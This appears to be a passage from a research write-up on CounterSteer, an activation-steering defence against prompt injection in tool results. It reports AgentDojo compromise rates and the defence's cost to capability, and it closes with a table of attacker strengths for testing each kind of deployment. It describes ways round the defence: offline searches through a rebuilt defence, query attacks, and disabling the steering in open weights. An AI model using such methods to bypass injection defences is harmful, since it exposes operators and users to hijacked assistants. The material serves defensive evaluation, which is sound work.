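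CounterSteer was built for this deployment. AgentDojo's fixed attacks compromised 10% to 49% of episodes on five open models without the defence, and 0.6% to 7.9% with it. Two of the models, GLM-4.5-Air and Gemma 4 31B, have not been tested against adaptive attacks, so their results measure only how well CounterSteer stops known attacks.

To use CounterSteer, the operator has to be able to edit activations and mark which tokens came from a tool. A business that rents a model through another company's interface can't install CounterSteer on its own. CounterSteer steers only what tools return, so it doesn't protect against text that a user copies from a malicious web page into the chat.

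Steering can also make the assistant worse at working with a document. When Russinovich placed test questions inside steered text, gpt-oss-20b did as well as before on school mathematics, but its multiple-choice score fell by 10.8 percentage points and its score for following formatting instructions fell by 15.2 points. He advises operators whose assistants reason over retrieved text to check for this loss themselves.

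With open weights, an attacker can search on their own hardware for as long as they like, but may get only a few chances to place the finished text in front of a particular assistant. If many operators use the same model and the released vector, one successful text could work on all of them. No central provider would see the attempts, and an operator that noticed one would have no automatic way to warn the others.

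A credible test needs an attacker who can rebuild the defence and search without a tight limit, but can change only the text the assistant retrieves. The test should also include a query attack, because a simple search over wordings did better against CounterSteer than the gradient searches did.

### Matching the attacker to the deployment

The table gives the weakest attacker that a credible test should include for each deployment. Stronger attackers are also worth testing. For example, an attack that uses the exact steering vector shows how much protection a hosted service would lose if the vector leaked.

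| Deployment | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can change | Weakest attacker for a credible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model behind an interface | Replies, and perhaps token probabilities | Their own prompts | A query attack by someone who knows the defence's design, with several hundred queries per goal and conversations of several turns |
| Hosted service that steers a public model | Replies, the public weights and the published recipe | Their own prompts | An attack through a rebuilt defence, with a long search and several finished prompts tried on the service |
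| Open weights that the attacker runs | Everything | Everything, including the steering | Someone who turns the steering off and edits activations or fine-tunes the weights |
| Open weights that an honest operator runs | The public weights, the recipe and often the vector | Only the text that the assistant retrieves | An attack through a rebuilt defence, and a query attack that adapts to the assistant's behaviour |
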